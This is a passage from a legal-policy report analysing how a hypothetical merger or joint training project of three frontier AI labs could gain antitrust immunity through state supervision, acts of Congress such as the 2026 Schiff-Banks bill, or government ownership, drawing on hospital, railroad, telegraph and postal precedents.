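The wine system met the clear articulation condition because the legislature plainly wanted to stop discounting. But it failed the supervision condition, because California enforced whatever prices the companies chose without setting them or checking whether they were reasonable.

In *Southern Motor Carriers Rate Conference v. United States* (1985), which concerned trucking companies that proposed joint rates to state regulators, the Court held that conduct can be immune if a state has a clear policy of permitting it, even if the state does not require it. California could therefore allow the three labs to merge without ordering them to.

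### Where companies have lost the immunity

*FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013) shows how a merger can fail the clear articulation test for immunity. Phoebe Putney Memorial and Palmyra were the only two hospitals in Dougherty County, Georgia, and together held 86 percent of the local market, according to Quimbee's *Federal Trade Commission v. Phoebe Putney Health System, Inc*. Phoebe Putney's parent company arranged for a public hospital authority to buy Palmyra. A Georgia law let such authorities acquire hospitals, and the defendants argued that the legislature must have foreseen that some purchases would reduce competition.

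All nine justices disagreed. States routinely give ordinary corporations the power to buy things, and this doesn't mean they want the buyers to become monopolies. Faegre Baker Daniels (2013) reports that twenty states had supported the FTC. Under a looser test, a legislature that created a local body would have had to say explicitly that it did not want the body to restrict competition.

This was the Court's first use of the doctrine in a section 7 case, so it is the closest precedent for the labs. It is also a warning about timing, because the $195 million purchase had already closed and Georgia's limits on who could open or take over a hospital made it hard to undo. In 2015 the FTC settled without making Phoebe Putney sell Palmyra.

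In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court denied immunity to title insurers in Wisconsin and Montana because state officials had not adequately supervised their fees. The insurers, which protect property buyers against hidden claims on the land, had jointly set their fees for searching property records. They filed the fees with state regulators, and the fees took effect unless a regulator objected in time. Officials in the two states at most checked the arithmetic, and they left some filings unchecked.

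In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state agency controlled by active members of the industry it regulates has immunity only if the state supervises it. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market. The case arose after North Carolina's dental board, which consisted of six dentists, a hygienist and a consumer, sent letters ordering people who were not dentists to stop selling teeth whitening, a service that many dentists also sold.

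### Certificates for hospital mergers

The closest existing model for a merger of the labs is the certificate of public advantage, which a state uses to approve a hospital merger that might otherwise be illegal, promising to supervise the merged hospitals. Sixteen states have laws allowing these certificates, according to Healthcare Dive. Rahul Rao, then a deputy director of the FTC's Bureau of Competition, told KFF Health News that only about ten mergers in three decades had relied on one.

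Tennessee's law requires applicants to show that the likely benefits of merging outweigh the likely harm from lost competition. In February 2016 the two largest hospital systems in the northeast of the state, Mountain States Health Alliance and Wellmont Health System, applied for a certificate. They argued that the merger would cut duplication and pay for rural hospitals that might otherwise close. FTC staff opposed it. Because the merged system would also serve part of southwest Virginia, the companies obtained a separate agreement from that state. They became Ballad Health in 2018.

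Tennessee's terms limit Ballad's prices and require it to provide charity care and to spend on areas such as mental health, children's services and rural care. A monitor checks its compliance, and the state decides each year whether the merger still benefits the public.

Quality of care initially counted for 20 percent of Tennessee's annual score for Ballad, but Ballad got full credit on three quarters of those measures for reporting any figure at all. KFF Health News found that only 5 percent of the score depended on how well the hospitals performed. Ballad missed about three quarters of the state's quality goals over four fiscal years and kept its certificate. Tennessee raised the weight of quality to 40 percent in 2025.

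### What happened to prices and care

The Tennessee Department of Health's *Certificate of Public Advantage Department Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to June 2025 and gives a mixed picture.

| Measure | Around the merger | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure ulcer rate | 1.07 (2017) | 0.18 (2025) |
| Patients screened appropriately for diabetes | 71.2% (2018) | 85.4% (2025) |
| Preventable hospital stays per 1,000 adults | 25.6 (2017) | 20.0 (2024) |
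| Good communication from nurses, as patients rated it | 82.8% (2017) | 77.5% (2025) |
| Patients willing to recommend the hospital | 73.7% (2017) | 60.5% (2025) |

Ballad has blamed the pandemic for its quality problems. The pandemic probably contributed, but the share of patients who would recommend their hospital had already fallen to 68.3 percent in 2019. Healthcare Dive, citing KFF Health News, reported that emergency-room waits had more than tripled since the merger, but Ballad's figures for fiscal 2025 show shorter waits than at the starting point.

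The monitor found that Ballad had kept within its price limits. This does not show that patients and insurers pay less than they would have paid two competing systems. The FTC was still studying Ballad's effect on prices as of April 2026.

Ballad's defenders have a reasonable case on access, which was the main reason for the merger. Tennessee credits Ballad with preserving rural hospitals and reopening one in Lee County, Virginia. It also cites $65.8 million of charity care in fiscal 2025, though Ballad had earlier fallen about $191 million short of its charity promises over five years. The department concluded that the merger still benefits the public. But in June 2026, a Virginia commission listed two of Ballad's rural hospitals as at risk of closure, according to Electric 94.9's *Two rural Ballad Health hospitals at risk of closure* (2026).

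### The end of the certificate

The FTC's broader objection is that state supervision tends to weaken over time while the monopoly remains. In a letter to a Tennessee legislator on April 1, 2026, senior FTC officials warned that merged hospitals often lobby to loosen or repeal the conditions they accepted. If a certificate ends before a competitor arrives, a hospital that avoided antitrust law when it merged also escapes state regulation. The officials called this "the worst possible outcome for patients". At Mission Health in North Carolina, the FTC found that prices for privately insured inpatients rose about 25 percent under a certificate and at least another 38 percent after its repeal.

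Tennessee decided to end the certificate anyway. The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 2414* (2026), which became law in May 2026, ends it on June 30, 2028. The price limits continue for up to five more years but end sooner if a new acute care hospital opens in the area. State Senator Rusty Crowe argued that Ballad would again be subject to the ordinary monopoly laws. Ballad's spokesperson said that the legislature had created the certificate law and should decide its future.

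Crowe was right that prosecutors could challenge Ballad's later conduct, but doing so would not bring back the two hospital systems that merged to form Ballad. The legislature did accept one of the FTC's points. New acute care hospitals in Ballad's area will no longer need the state's permission to open, a requirement that incumbents can use to delay a rival. This change might attract a competitor.

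### A similar law for AI labs

Suppose California passed a law like Tennessee's for frontier labs, and then certified variant 1, the full merger of A, B and C.

Clear articulation would be the easier requirement to meet. A California law could expressly let frontier labs combine, even where this substantially lessens competition, if a state agency finds that the benefits outweigh the harm. Delaware, where many large companies are incorporated, would also need a new law. Its corporate code lets companies merge, but this is the kind of general power that was not enough in *Phoebe Putney*.

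Active supervision would be much harder. Ballad's regulators can compare its hospitals with others elsewhere, but the only domestic lab California could compare with the combined lab would be Lab D. A limit on price increases might also achieve little in a market where prices normally fall. If a task costs $10 today and competition would have cut that to $5 within a year, a combined lab that still charged $10 would obey the limit while charging twice the competitive price. The agency would have to estimate what three separate labs would have charged and how good their next models would have been.

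The agency would also need experts who understand frontier training, and most of them work for the labs. If engineers from A, B and C controlled the agency, it would have the same problem as the dental board. If it hired independent staff but let the lab's price lists take effect unread, a customer could cite *Ticor*.

The joint project in variant 2 would be somewhat easier to supervise. Officials could approve the contract, check how the labs shared their chips, and leave prices to competition. For as long as the project lasted, they would still have to review the parts of it that restricted competition.

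### Customers in other states

A national market for AI does not by itself rule out immunity. Nearly 95 percent of California's raisins went to buyers in other states (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *American Constitutionalism*, 2013), so outsiders paid for most of the program upheld in *Parker*. California's lawyers could also cite *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld the state's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the cost fell on farmers outside California.

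But California was regulating raisins grown in California. A lab may train its models in Texas and sell them to a hospital in Ohio, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether one state can immunize a merger of such companies. Ballad needed approval from both Tennessee and Virginia, which suggests that each affected state should have a say. For the labs, that could mean all fifty states. Delaware's claim to decide for the others would be especially weak if its only connection with a lab was that the lab was incorporated there.

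A California certificate also would not stop Ohio's attorney general from suing under Ohio antitrust law over harm to Ohio customers, because *Parker* interprets only a federal statute.

California would also have trouble supervising prices. If it supervised only what Californians paid, the Ohio hospital could argue that nobody was supervising the price it paid and that the immunity did not cover that price. If California controlled prices everywhere, it would be regulating sales in Ohio. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law that tied beer prices there to prices in neighboring states, because it interfered with sales outside Connecticut. A certificate that gave California businesses cheaper access to the models could be challenged as discrimination against other states.

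### When Washington disagrees

Congress could override the arrangement. In *Parker*, the Court assumed that Congress could have forbidden California's raisin program and that a federal raisin program would have replaced it. The state program survived partly because federal farm policy supported it. A federal department that wanted the AI merger might welcome California's help at first, but a later Congress could pass a law that conflicted with the certificate.

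The two governments could also clash over how to run the combined lab. To satisfy *Midcal*, California officials would need to see what the lab was doing and be able to veto parts of it. If the purpose of the merger was secret military work, the federal department might refuse to show it to them. States generally can't regulate the federal government's own operations, so California would probably lose a dispute over that work. Commercial decisions that depended on the military work, such as how many chips to reserve for hospitals, might then lack valid state supervision.

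State law could do more than section 708 about a refusal like Lab C's in variant 3. California's raisin program bound growers who objected to it, including Brown. A state might similarly order C to take part in a joint project, but it would probably have to pay for any chips it took. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a federal program requiring growers to set aside raisins was a taking that required compensation. If C's data centers were in Texas, California could not take them even if it paid.

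## Immunity granted by Congress

Congress, unlike any single state, can exempt a merger from both federal and state antitrust law. It wrote the federal antitrust laws, and a valid federal statute overrides conflicting state law. One act could therefore stop suits by the Justice Department, a state attorney general such as Ohio's, and a private plaintiff such as a hospital in Texas. If Labs A, B and C are to merge and stay in private hands, such an act is the only route that would not depend on an untested reading of an older law.

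Congress is slow, though, and a later Congress can change its mind. Because judges read exemptions narrowly, the text also has to be explicit. A statute that merely called the combined lab a national priority would achieve little. It would have to settle at least six things:

- what conduct it protects, and whether that includes what the combined lab does after the merger;
- which official must approve the deal, and by what standard;
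- what conditions the companies must meet;
- how long the protection and the conditions last;
- whether it blocks claims under state law;
- whether customers can still sue, and what they get instead if they can't.

### Earlier bargains

Congress has granted antitrust immunity in several industries. Some of the laws permit mergers, while others protect only cooperation between companies that stay separate.

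| Law | What the companies gained | What they gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph mergers, 1943 | Exemption from laws against mergers | Overseas cables, and the freedom to lay off long-serving staff for four years |
| Football leagues, 1966 | Exemption for combining leagues, with no official to approve it | Any plan that would reduce the number of teams |
| Bank mergers, 1966 | A short deadline for antitrust suits, and a public-interest defense | The freedom to merge without a regulator's approval |
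| Newspapers, 1970 | Joint advertising prices | The right to combine their newsrooms |
| Railroad mergers, in the 1995 version | Exemption from antitrust law and from other laws that stand in the way | Control over the terms, which a federal board can set |
| Research ventures, 1984 | Milder treatment in court, and no treble damages | Secrecy about who is taking part and why |
| Cyber threat sharing, 2015 | Exemption for exchanging warnings and help | Use of the information for other purposes |

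The telegraph law is the closest to variant 1. By the early 1940s Postal Telegraph, Western Union's only large domestic rival, was losing money and surviving on federal loans. In March 1943 Congress let domestic telegraph companies merge if the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found that a merger would serve the public interest. The FCC approved Western Union's takeover of Postal that September.

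Western Union got a near-monopoly on domestic telegrams, but the FCC already regulated its rates. No agency has that power over frontier labs. Postal was also close to being a failing firm, whereas Labs B and C are healthy. The condition about overseas cables proved weak, since Western Union kept that business until 1963.

Congress may ask for little in return for an antitrust exemption, as the merger of two football leagues shows. The National Football League and the younger American Football League had been bidding against each other for players, and in June 1966 they agreed to merge. The chairman of the House Judiciary Committee did not act quickly to help them, but two Louisiana legislators, Senator Russell Long and Representative Hale Boggs, got an exemption for the merger attached to an unrelated tax bill. The league awarded New Orleans a team on November 1, and President Johnson signed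 the bill a week later.

The condition that the number of teams increase helped fans in cities without a team, but not the players, who lost most of their bargaining power when the bidding for them ended. Frontier researchers would be in a similar position, and a promise by the combined lab to release more models would not help them either.

The exemption did not cover everything the merged league did afterward. In 1986 a jury found that the league had monopolized professional football at the expense of a newer rival, the United States Football League. It awarded one dollar in damages, trebled to three under antitrust law. In *American Needle v. NFL* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the teams' joint licensing of their logos could be challenged under the Sherman Act.

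### Regulators with the power to exempt

Congress has given railroads a standing exemption from the antitrust laws and "all other law, including State and municipal law", as far as necessary to carry out an approved merger. The Surface Transportation Board decides whether a merger of large railroads serves the public interest, and harm to competition is only one of the factors it considers, along with service, finances and the interests of workers. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that this exemption could override even the railroads' contracts with their unions.

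In 1996 the Justice Department urged the Surface Transportation Board to reject Union Pacific's purchase of its rival Southern Pacific, but the board approved it on terms that let another railroad run trains over about 4,000 miles of the merged company's track. The next year, trains backed up around Houston and then across much of the West. The board used its emergency powers to let a smaller railroad carry some of the freight. Shippers could not undo the merger through an antitrust suit, but a regulator could intervene quickly.

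Congress responded to *Philadelphia National Bank* with the Bank Merger Act of 1966, which kept antitrust lawsuits against bank mergers but changed the rules for them. Once a bank regulator approves a merger, the Justice Department normally has 30 days to sue, and a suit in that time automatically delays the deal. If nobody sues, the merger itself is safe from later antitrust challenge, except under the Sherman Act's ban on monopolization. The act also protected some completed mergers, including the one that formed Manufacturers Hanover, even though a court had already ruled that merger illegal.

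If the Justice Department sues, the banks can argue that benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm to competition. Judges otherwise refuse to weigh the two in this way. Congress could write a similar defense for national security, though it might not protect the labs. In *United States v. Third National Bank in Nashville* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the banks had to prove the benefits and show that they could not reasonably have obtained them without merging. Under the same test, Labs A, B and C would again have to explain why a joint project was not enough.

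### Laws that protect cooperation

The Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970 allows nearly the opposite of variant 2. Two newspapers in the same city may share printing presses and set advertising prices together if their newsrooms stay independent, whereas the labs in variant 2 would share the work that makes their products different and compete on sales. The attorney general must approve any new newspaper arrangement, and at least one of the papers must be in danger of failing.

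The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers less protection, but its conditions are less demanding. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that under the Act, courts must judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, which weighs a venture's benefits to competition against its harm, instead of condemning them automatically. The Act can also limit plaintiffs to their actual losses. If the three labs' joint training cost customers $8 billion, a court could award them that amount but not treble it to $24 billion. The labs would have to notify the Justice Department and the FTC to get this limit.

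The research act does not authorize a merger. It also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would not protect a promise by the labs not to train models outside the joint project. Felstead wants Congress to allow such limits for a limited time, subject to review, when they respond to a specific danger in a model.

Most AI proposals follow the model of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the act, companies do not violate the antitrust laws when they exchange information about cyber threats, or help each other respond, for a cybersecurity purpose. Before sharing information, they must remove personal details unrelated to the threat. The act has an expiry date, and it lapsed for about six weeks in late 2025. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long renewal. A temporary exemption would be an awkward way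 to protect a merger, because the labs could not separate each time it lapsed.

### Constitutional limits

If Congress leaves the decision about a merger to an official, it has to supply a standard. The Supreme Court struck down the law in *Schechter* partly because it lacked an adequate one, but the Court has accepted broad standards in railroad cases. In *New York Central Securities Corp. v. United States* (1932), it upheld a law that let a commission approve railroad combinations "in the public interest", a phrase that the rest of the law tied to adequate and efficient transportation. A law on AI mergers could likewise define the security need that a merger had to meet.

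Congress has less freedom to let companies regulate their competitors. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the largest coal producers and a majority of miners could set wages and hours for everyone else. A statute that let Labs A and B set the terms on which Lab C had to join would be open to the same objection.

Congress can name the companies it exempts. Lab D might argue that exempting only the other three denies it equal protection, but courts usually uphold an economic law if there is any rational reason for it. Congress could also describe the companies without naming them, as it did in the telegraph law. An exemption for labs with more than 20 percent of frontier-model sales would cover A, B and C but not D.

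Naming a company to burden it is riskier. The Constitution forbids bills of attainder, which are laws that punish particular people without a trial. The Supreme Court has never squarely decided whether this ban protects corporations, and lower courts have been reluctant to find a violation. In 2018 a federal appeals court upheld a ban on government use of software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in 2024 the same court rejected TikTok's challenge to the law that required its sale. Both times the court found that the law's purpose was security rather than punishment. Lab C would have a better case if legislators had said in floor debate that they wanted to punish it for refusing.

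If Congress forced Lab C into the merger, the Fifth Amendment would require just compensation, which normally means market value. Handing C to another private company would not by itself make the taking illegal. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a city could take homes for a private redevelopment because the plan as a whole served a public purpose. Compensation is based on the owner's loss, so C's shareholders could not claim a share of the extra value that A and B expected from combining.

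Even so, if the market valued C at $300 billion, somebody would have to pay that much. The payment would buy data centers, models and contracts, but the researchers could still resign, since the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor.

An exemption could also apply to lawsuits that customers had already filed, because Congress may change the law for cases still in progress. But the Supreme Court held in *Plaut v. Spendthrift Farm* (1995) that Congress may not reopen final judgments, so a customer who had already won damages in a final judgment would keep them.

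### The defense bill and the waiver request

The exemption that Congress debated in 2026 is much narrower than the labs would need for a merger. It would cover talks about safety and security, and agreements to delay or limit the development or release of models.

By June 2026 Anthropic had raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause in AI development. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. In June, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered an exemption as an amendment to the House's annual defense bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a similar amendment in the Senate, one of more than 100 that senators filed that day (Congressional Record, *Senate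 Resolution 801*, 2026).

Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense bill earlier in the year. But on July 14, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the bill because they opposed the Iran war and the bill's cost, according to an account posted by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). On July 23, Schiff, Banks, Latta and Representative George Whitesides introduced the exemption as a separate bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act.

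Dario Amodei's essay of September 12 then drew much more attention to the issue by calling for a narrow waiver so that labs could coordinate on pacing. OpenAI replied that it would not wait for one. This was risky because the Schiff-Banks bill would protect a coordinated delay only if the companies notified the Justice Department before starting it. The plaintiffs in *Buist* sued within a week.

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while also seeking permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", implying that the leading labs wanted to keep newcomers out. Law360 describes the request as a broad exemption, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Some critics of big companies were just as suspicious,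 including Hanley and Rao (2026), who called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Ferguson's objection is weaker than it sounds, because a lab that wants slower progress has good reason to ask both for rules that bind everyone and for permission to cooperate until those rules exist. The worry that immunity would shield the largest labs from competition is more serious, since they could agree on a pace that suits them and then press smaller labs to follow.

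By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate version had passed only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The exemption had still not become law on November 12, when Democrats were trying to remove an unrelated provision on military technology from the bill (Ioanes (2026), *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). The separate bill had not advanced either. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), which tracks the Senate version, lists no action after the bill's introduction.

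The Schiff-Banks bill has the clearest antitrust language of any current proposal on frontier AI. A bipartisan discussion draft backed by Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is less direct. It would extend the 2015 cybersecurity law, including its antitrust protection, through fiscal 2035, according to ArcaMax.

### What the Schiff-Banks bill would protect

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers two kinds of conduct. Companies could exchange information or assistance about a listed AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce such a risk, after giving the Justice Department written notice of the danger and the proposed limit.

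The listed risks include theft or dangerous use of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of the other dangers substantially more likely.

The bill's "exemption" works as an antitrust defense. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk, and that no more than an insubstantial part of its action served any other purpose. It would also need internal controls on how it used any information or help it received. The defense would apply in private suits. It would also cover state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal ones, because the bill borrows the 2015 law's definition of the antitrust laws.

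The attorney general could ask a court to stop a delay likely to make AI risks worse overall, even if the companies had proved their defense. One example might be a delay by American labs that let a less careful Chinese lab take the lead.

Latta's June amendment protected the exchange of information to coordinate a delay. The July bill also protects the agreement to delay. The amendment would have required notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department and let either agency seek an injunction, while the July bill leaves the FTC out of both steps.

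According to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolization would stay illegal. The text expressly says so only for exchanges of information and assistance, not for agreements to delay. The exclusive-purpose test should catch a price-fixing scheme disguised as an agreement to delay, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

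The bill has other gaps. Companies would have to give notice of a delay but would not need approval. The notice would stay secret, so a customer might not learn why a new model was late. The bill sets no end date for either a delay or the exemption.

The bill would not help with variant 1, because it has no provision on acquisitions and a merger of three commercial labs could hardly be exclusively for security. For variant 2, the bill defines assistance broadly enough to include hardware and staff. The labs could probably pool chips to build a model that detected theft of their systems, but not to train the main model that each sold to hospitals.

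### Exemption, guidance or no change

Supporters of an exemption point first to theft by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on large numbers of answers from another developer's model. Senator Adam Schiff's office says that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. One American lab may see only part of such a campaign, but the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, testified that its members had not discussed how to counter distillation because of antitrust concerns (Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*).

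The FTC and the Justice Department could provide some help without Congress by explaining which kinds of cooperation they consider lawful, as they did for cybersecurity in April 2014. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them in May to do the same for AI safety and security. Guidance is also easier than a statute to revise as the technology changes.

The best reply is that guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or states. Just Security notes that companies remained unsure after the 2014 statement, and Congress passed the cybersecurity law 20 months later. The law may have changed little about what was legal, but it gave companies far more certainty. The article comes from people at the Law Reform Institute, which advised the bill's sponsors and supports the bill. Its point about private suits is still correct, as *Buist* illustrates.

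An exemption might reassure the labs less than its supporters expect. Good faith and exclusive purpose are questions of fact, so a customer's suit could get past the early stages, and the labs would then have to hand over years of messages. A cautious company lawyer might still tell researchers not to contact rival labs.

Many antitrust specialists do not want an exemption. The most common view among the expert panel in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was that the agencies should give guidance but Congress should stay out. One contributor said industries have long used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. The Chamber chose the panel and does not give a count, so the report is useful for its arguments but not as a measure of expert opinion.

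Opponents of any change say courts can already tell useful safety work from a cartel. This is convincing for shared test methods or warnings about a stolen model, but less so for an agreement to hold back a product, which looks like a limit on output. Under *Professional Engineers*, the labs could not defend such an agreement by citing public safety. One of the Chamber's own contributors also raised that case.

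Another contributor preferred direct regulation. If a regulator ordered every lab to wait 60 days before releasing a dangerous model, the labs would not need to agree on anything, and small labs would have to follow the same rule. This would be better than a private pact if the regulator existed and acted in time. Until one does, there is a reasonable case for a narrow exemption for agreed delays, provided that an official can end a delay and customers eventually learn about it.

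These arguments do not support a merger. Labs that share warnings or postpone a release can go back to competing the next month. The usual objections to an exemption, that companies will abuse it and that Congress will fail to foresee its effects, are much stronger for a merger because it is permanent.

### A statute for Labs A, B and C

A law for variant 1 could borrow from several of the earlier bargains. In outline, it might read as follows:

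1. **Conduct.** The act protects a single merger agreement, which the labs must file with the government and complete within a year. It does not protect later purchases, such as Lab D, or anything the combined lab does to its customers and rivals.
2. **Approval.** A commission with its own technical staff decides, after hearing from the Justice Department, the FTC and the public. It must identify a specific security need and find that a joint project would not meet it.
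3. **Conditions.** The combined lab must supply independent toolmakers on fair terms and keep renting chips to Lab D. Its price cap falls each year, as prices in this market normally do.
4. **Duration.** Immunity for the merger itself is permanent. The conditions last until rivals hold at least 40 percent of sales, so that the lab cannot outlast them as a monopoly.
5. **State law.** The act overrides state antitrust law as it applies to the merger. State consumer-protection and contract law stay in force.
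6. **Private suits.** Anyone who objects to the approval has 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. After that, nobody can sue over the merger, but customers can seek refunds from the commission if the lab breaks a condition, and can sue over new antitrust violations.

The labs would probably accept the conditions on toolmakers and chips, but they would resist a commission that could order refunds, because it would have to see their costs and plans. Customers would object to losing treble damages for the merger itself. An open-ended power to split the company later would worry investors, so if Congress wants that option, it should say so before the labs sign.

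The fourth item is the hardest to get right. Permanent immunity makes the deal attractive, since no board would want to merge three labs' code and staff under a protection that might expire. It also means the commission can only manage the damage if the merger turns out badly. A shorter immunity would give the government more control but could leave the merger open to challenge after it expired, as section 708 might.

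Variant 2 would need a much shorter law. Congress could exempt joint training for five years, list what the labs may exchange, and leave prices and sales under ordinary antitrust law. Each lab would keep the right to train its own models. The main advantage over section 708 would be more practical supervision, since Congress might require officials to audit the project regularly instead of attending every meeting.

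In variant 3, the same law could let A and B merge without C, though the commission would have to reconsider whether that merger met the security need. If Congress also wanted C included, it would have to authorize a taking and provide the money. The government would then be buying a frontier lab and would have to decide whether to keep it or transfer it to A and B.

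## When the government owns the combined lab

If the government buys the labs and keeps them, most of the earlier antitrust problems disappear. The antitrust laws apply to companies and individuals, not to federal agencies, so nobody could sue an agency under those laws for buying Labs A, B and C and running them as one. Most other forms of government involvement give the combined lab less protection.

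| Who runs the combined lab | Can a customer sue it under antitrust law? |
|---|---|
| A federal agency | No |
| A corporation that the government owns | Probably not, but it depends on the statute that creates it |
| A private company in which the government holds shares | Yes |
| A private contractor working under federal direction | Yes, except perhaps over what officials told it to do |

### Why nobody can sue the United States

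The main case is *Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004). Flamingo made mail sacks for the US Postal Service until it lost the contract. It then sued, alleging that the Postal Service was trying to create a monopoly in making mail sacks.

In a unanimous opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court held that people could sue the Postal Service because Congress had given it the power to "sue and be sued". Flamingo lost on the separate question of whether the Sherman Act applied to the Postal Service, because the act covers any "person", a word that includes corporations but not the United States.

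This reading of "person" goes back to the Supreme Court's *United States v. Cooper Corporation* (1941). The government had sued tire makers for treble damages, which only a "person" could claim. The Court held that the United States was not a "person" and noted that if it were, others could sue it too. In 1955 Congress gave the government its own right to damages but did not change the definition of "person".

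The Postal Service counted as part of the United States because Congress had made it an "independent establishment" of the executive branch. The Court added that the Service aimed only to break even, had to deliver everywhere and could not set postage by itself. A federal AI agency that sold models to hospitals at prices it set itself would look more like a business, and a customer suing the agency would stress that difference.

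That argument would probably fail. In *Sea-Land Service, Inc. v. the Alaska Railroad* (1981), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, shielded a railroad that the United States owned and ran from an antitrust suit. Sea-Land, a shipping company, accused the railroad of conspiring with a private firm, Alaska Hydro-Train, to drive out competitors. It argued that a government business should obey the same laws as its rivals. The court said only Congress could make that choice and allowed neither damages nor an injunction.

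Both cases were about the Sherman Act. But the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Petitioner* in *Flamingo* notes that the Clayton Act defines "person" the same way, so section 7 should not cover an agency's purchase of the labs either.

### Government corporations

The government might prefer to own a corporation, which could pay researchers more than the civil service does. Under a 1945 law, an agency needs specific permission from Congress to create or acquire one.

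*Flamingo* left open whether the antitrust laws apply to federal corporations. The Sherman Act's definition of "person" includes corporations "existing under or authorized by" federal law, so a customer could reasonably argue that the Act covers them. But lower courts have treated the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, as outside the antitrust laws, and the D.C. Circuit cited one of those decisions with approval. Congress could remove the doubt with a sentence in the statute that sets up the corporation.

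### Selling the labs to an agency

If each lab signed its own contract to sell itself to a new federal agency, the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act would not require premerger notice or a waiting period, because it exempts "transfers to or from a Federal agency".

The exemption depends on exactly who is buying. According to FTC staff advice (2000), an agency organized as a corporation does not have to file, but a corporation that an agency controls does. The staff applied a similar distinction to a company that owned a Kentucky health insurer. A state university held about 85 percent of the company, but the company's sale still required notice. In 2022 the staff also refused to treat a foreign pension corporation as a government agency, even though a statute had created it. These opinions are informal, and the labs could avoid the problem by selling directly to a government department.

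The order of the sales matters too. If Lab A bought B and C and then sold the whole company to the government, those two purchases would be private mergers, subject to premerger notice and section 7. Three separate sales to the agency would avoid this.

The agency's protection would not cover what the labs agreed with each other before the sales closed, because until then they would still be competitors. In *Sea-Land*, Alaska Hydro-Train did not share the railroad's immunity. The trial court dismissed the claims against it because a transport regulator should look at them first, and Sea-Land remained free to sue again.

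The labs could legally join in asking Congress to buy them. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that rivals do not break antitrust law by lobbying for legislation, even if they intend the law to hurt a competitor. But the labs could not agree to hold out for a higher price. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court held that this was illegal price fixing, even though the customer was a government.

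Suppose Lab C is again worth $300 billion and the other labs' values are in proportion to their sales. All three would cost $1.08 trillion. If they secretly agreed to ask for 5 percent more, and the government paid it, taxpayers would lose $54 billion. Since 1990 the government has been able to claim treble damages for its own losses, so a later administration could sue for $162 billion. The labs would also take a risk if they agreed to stop training new models before the sale closed.

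No federal department has a trillion dollars available to buy the labs, so Congress would have to provide the money. It would make sense for Congress to deal with antitrust in the same law.

### Comsat, Amtrak and Conrail

Congress has built three large combined enterprises that resemble parts of this plan. It treated antitrust differently each time.

The *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* created Comsat to run the American part of a global satellite system. Some senators had wanted the government to own the system because they feared AT&T would control a private one. Congress instead chose a for-profit company that was expressly not a government agency. Telephone and telegraph carriers could together own up to half of its stock. They elected six of its fifteen directors, other shareholders elected six, and the president appointed three.

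The act gave Comsat no antitrust exemption and required the company and its owners to act consistently with the antitrust laws. It also gave all authorized carriers access on equal terms and required the Federal Communications Commission to ensure competition among equipment suppliers. This would be a good model for variant 2. The three labs could own up to half of a joint training company, and Lab D would be entitled to use the company's models on the same terms. But the labs would still have to follow ordinary antitrust law, and they would be asking to be exempt from it.

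Amtrak took over a service that private companies wanted to give up. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Amtrak at 50* (2020) explains that the railroads had been in poor financial health for decades, and that the *Rail Passenger Service Act of 1970* relieved them of their duty to run passenger trains. Under the act, the president appointed eight of Amtrak's fifteen directors. Railroads could own Amtrak's common stock, but the directors they elected could not vote on its contracts with railroads.

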